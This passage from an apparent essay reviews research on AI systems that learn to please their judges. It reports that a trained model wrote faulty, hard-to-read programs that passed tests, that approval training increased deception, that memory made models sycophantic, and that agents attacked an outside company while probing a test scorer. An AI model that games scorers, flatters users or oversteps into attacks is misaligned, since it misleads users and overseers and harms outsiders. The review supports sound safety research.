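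All the users were simulated, so these experiments show what a model can learn from such ratings, not how often real people give them. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators, and their programming task shows how little a system may need to know about its judges. Across programs, the reward for passing the two simplest tests correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' ratings, and those ratings correlated at only 0.63 with one another. The two tests therefore predicted an evaluator's judgement almost as well as another evaluator's rating did. The trained model had no information about the ten students who judged its work, but it learned to write faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the tests the students wrote. The shortened passages that undermine the study's results on reading tasks did not affect the programming task.

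Some later studies, but not all, have found similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models for the approval of simulated audiences and found that deceptive marketing and disinformation increased. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training that favoured a company's interests did not significantly increase uninstructed deception, while training for honesty reduced it. The experiments covered only a few open models and could easily have missed a modest increase, but they are still a reason to doubt that every flawed reward makes a model deceptive.

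The clearest case outside a laboratory is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse.

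### Flattery from a stored profile

Several studies have since tested whether memory has this effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared models with and without a stored profile of the user. With a profile, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Past conversations with the user had a much smaller effect on these three models, between 2% and 12%. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose by 25% with past conversations but did not change significantly with a profile. GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic with either.

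Some of this agreement does not depend on knowing the user. Invented conversations raised agreement in three of the models by 5%, 9% and 15%, so a long prompt may make some models more agreeable whatever it contains.

Knowledge of individuals seems to matter more here than in the persuasion experiments. A plausible reason is that persuasion depends on good arguments, which are mostly the same for everyone, whereas agreeing with someone requires knowing what they already think. Seeking approval is more like agreeing with people than persuading them, so the council members' views would be useful to a planner that seeks approval, even if their ages and occupations were not.

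A flatterer doesn't need much detail, however, and a single line such as "opposes higher fares" might be enough. *PersistBench* (2026) gives models factual questions alongside stored memories of a user's false or extreme opinions, and finds that a belief, a self-image or a claim to expertise can lead a model to echo the user.

Condensing what a system knows about a user can make the system more sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, which extract facts from earlier chats and store them. The models were more sycophantic with these memories than with the plain chat history, and the extraction step caused much of the increase. Extraction presumably keeps the user's opinions and drops the doubts and context around them. If so, a coarser model of the user produced more sycophancy than a finer one. Designers who want a safe coarse model have to choose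 which facts it leaves out, and they should start with the user's opinions about the matter under review.

### Harm that needs no model of people

Some harmful behaviour would remain even if human models were removed completely. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, judged that agents that had attacked an outside company during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. An agent can have that aim whether the scorer is a person or a program. In the experiments on one-step training, the language model that wrote ten identical tests for its own sorting program was also exploiting a scorer, and no human judgement was involved.

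When people do the scoring, a planner that learns about the scoring process gradually builds a model of those people. If it learns that the council approves badly ventilated networks, it has learned one fact about the council, even if it stores that fact as a property of networks. Path-specific objectives would give it no reason to change the members' opinions, but it could still exploit their failure to notice bad ventilation.

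### Which limits are worth having

Limits on what a system knows about individuals look worthwhile where a minority is vulnerable or where the system can benefit from echoing what somebody already believes. A chatbot for lonely people meets both conditions. These limits would do little against ordinary persuasion, since personal information increased the models' effect by only about 5% in the large study. The limits also have to cover what people type, since a planner that reads long emails from the council can build its own profiles.

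The case for withholding general psychology is harder to judge, because every model in these experiments had learned from enormous amounts of human writing. The success of plain facts suggests that a system ignorant of people could still be persuasive. The reward model that predicted changes of mind suggests that knowledge of people adds some persuasive power, at least for weaker models. Removing that knowledge also wouldn't make a system transparent, because an assistant can have a reason to hide information from a user even if it knows only how reliably she chooses.

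The missing comparison would hold the facts constant and vary only the information about people used to select them. Researchers could write a hundred true statements about a tram plan and show each reader ten. For one group, they would pick the statements at random. For a second, a program would pick them using only the average scores of earlier selections. A language model would choose for a third group, and for a fourth it would also have each reader's profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes a useful control in its sycophancy tests, giving some models the profile of a very different person. If the random selection changed nearly as many minds as the language model's, withholding knowledge of psychology from the system would do little to protect readers, and designers would do better to limit how much it may write.
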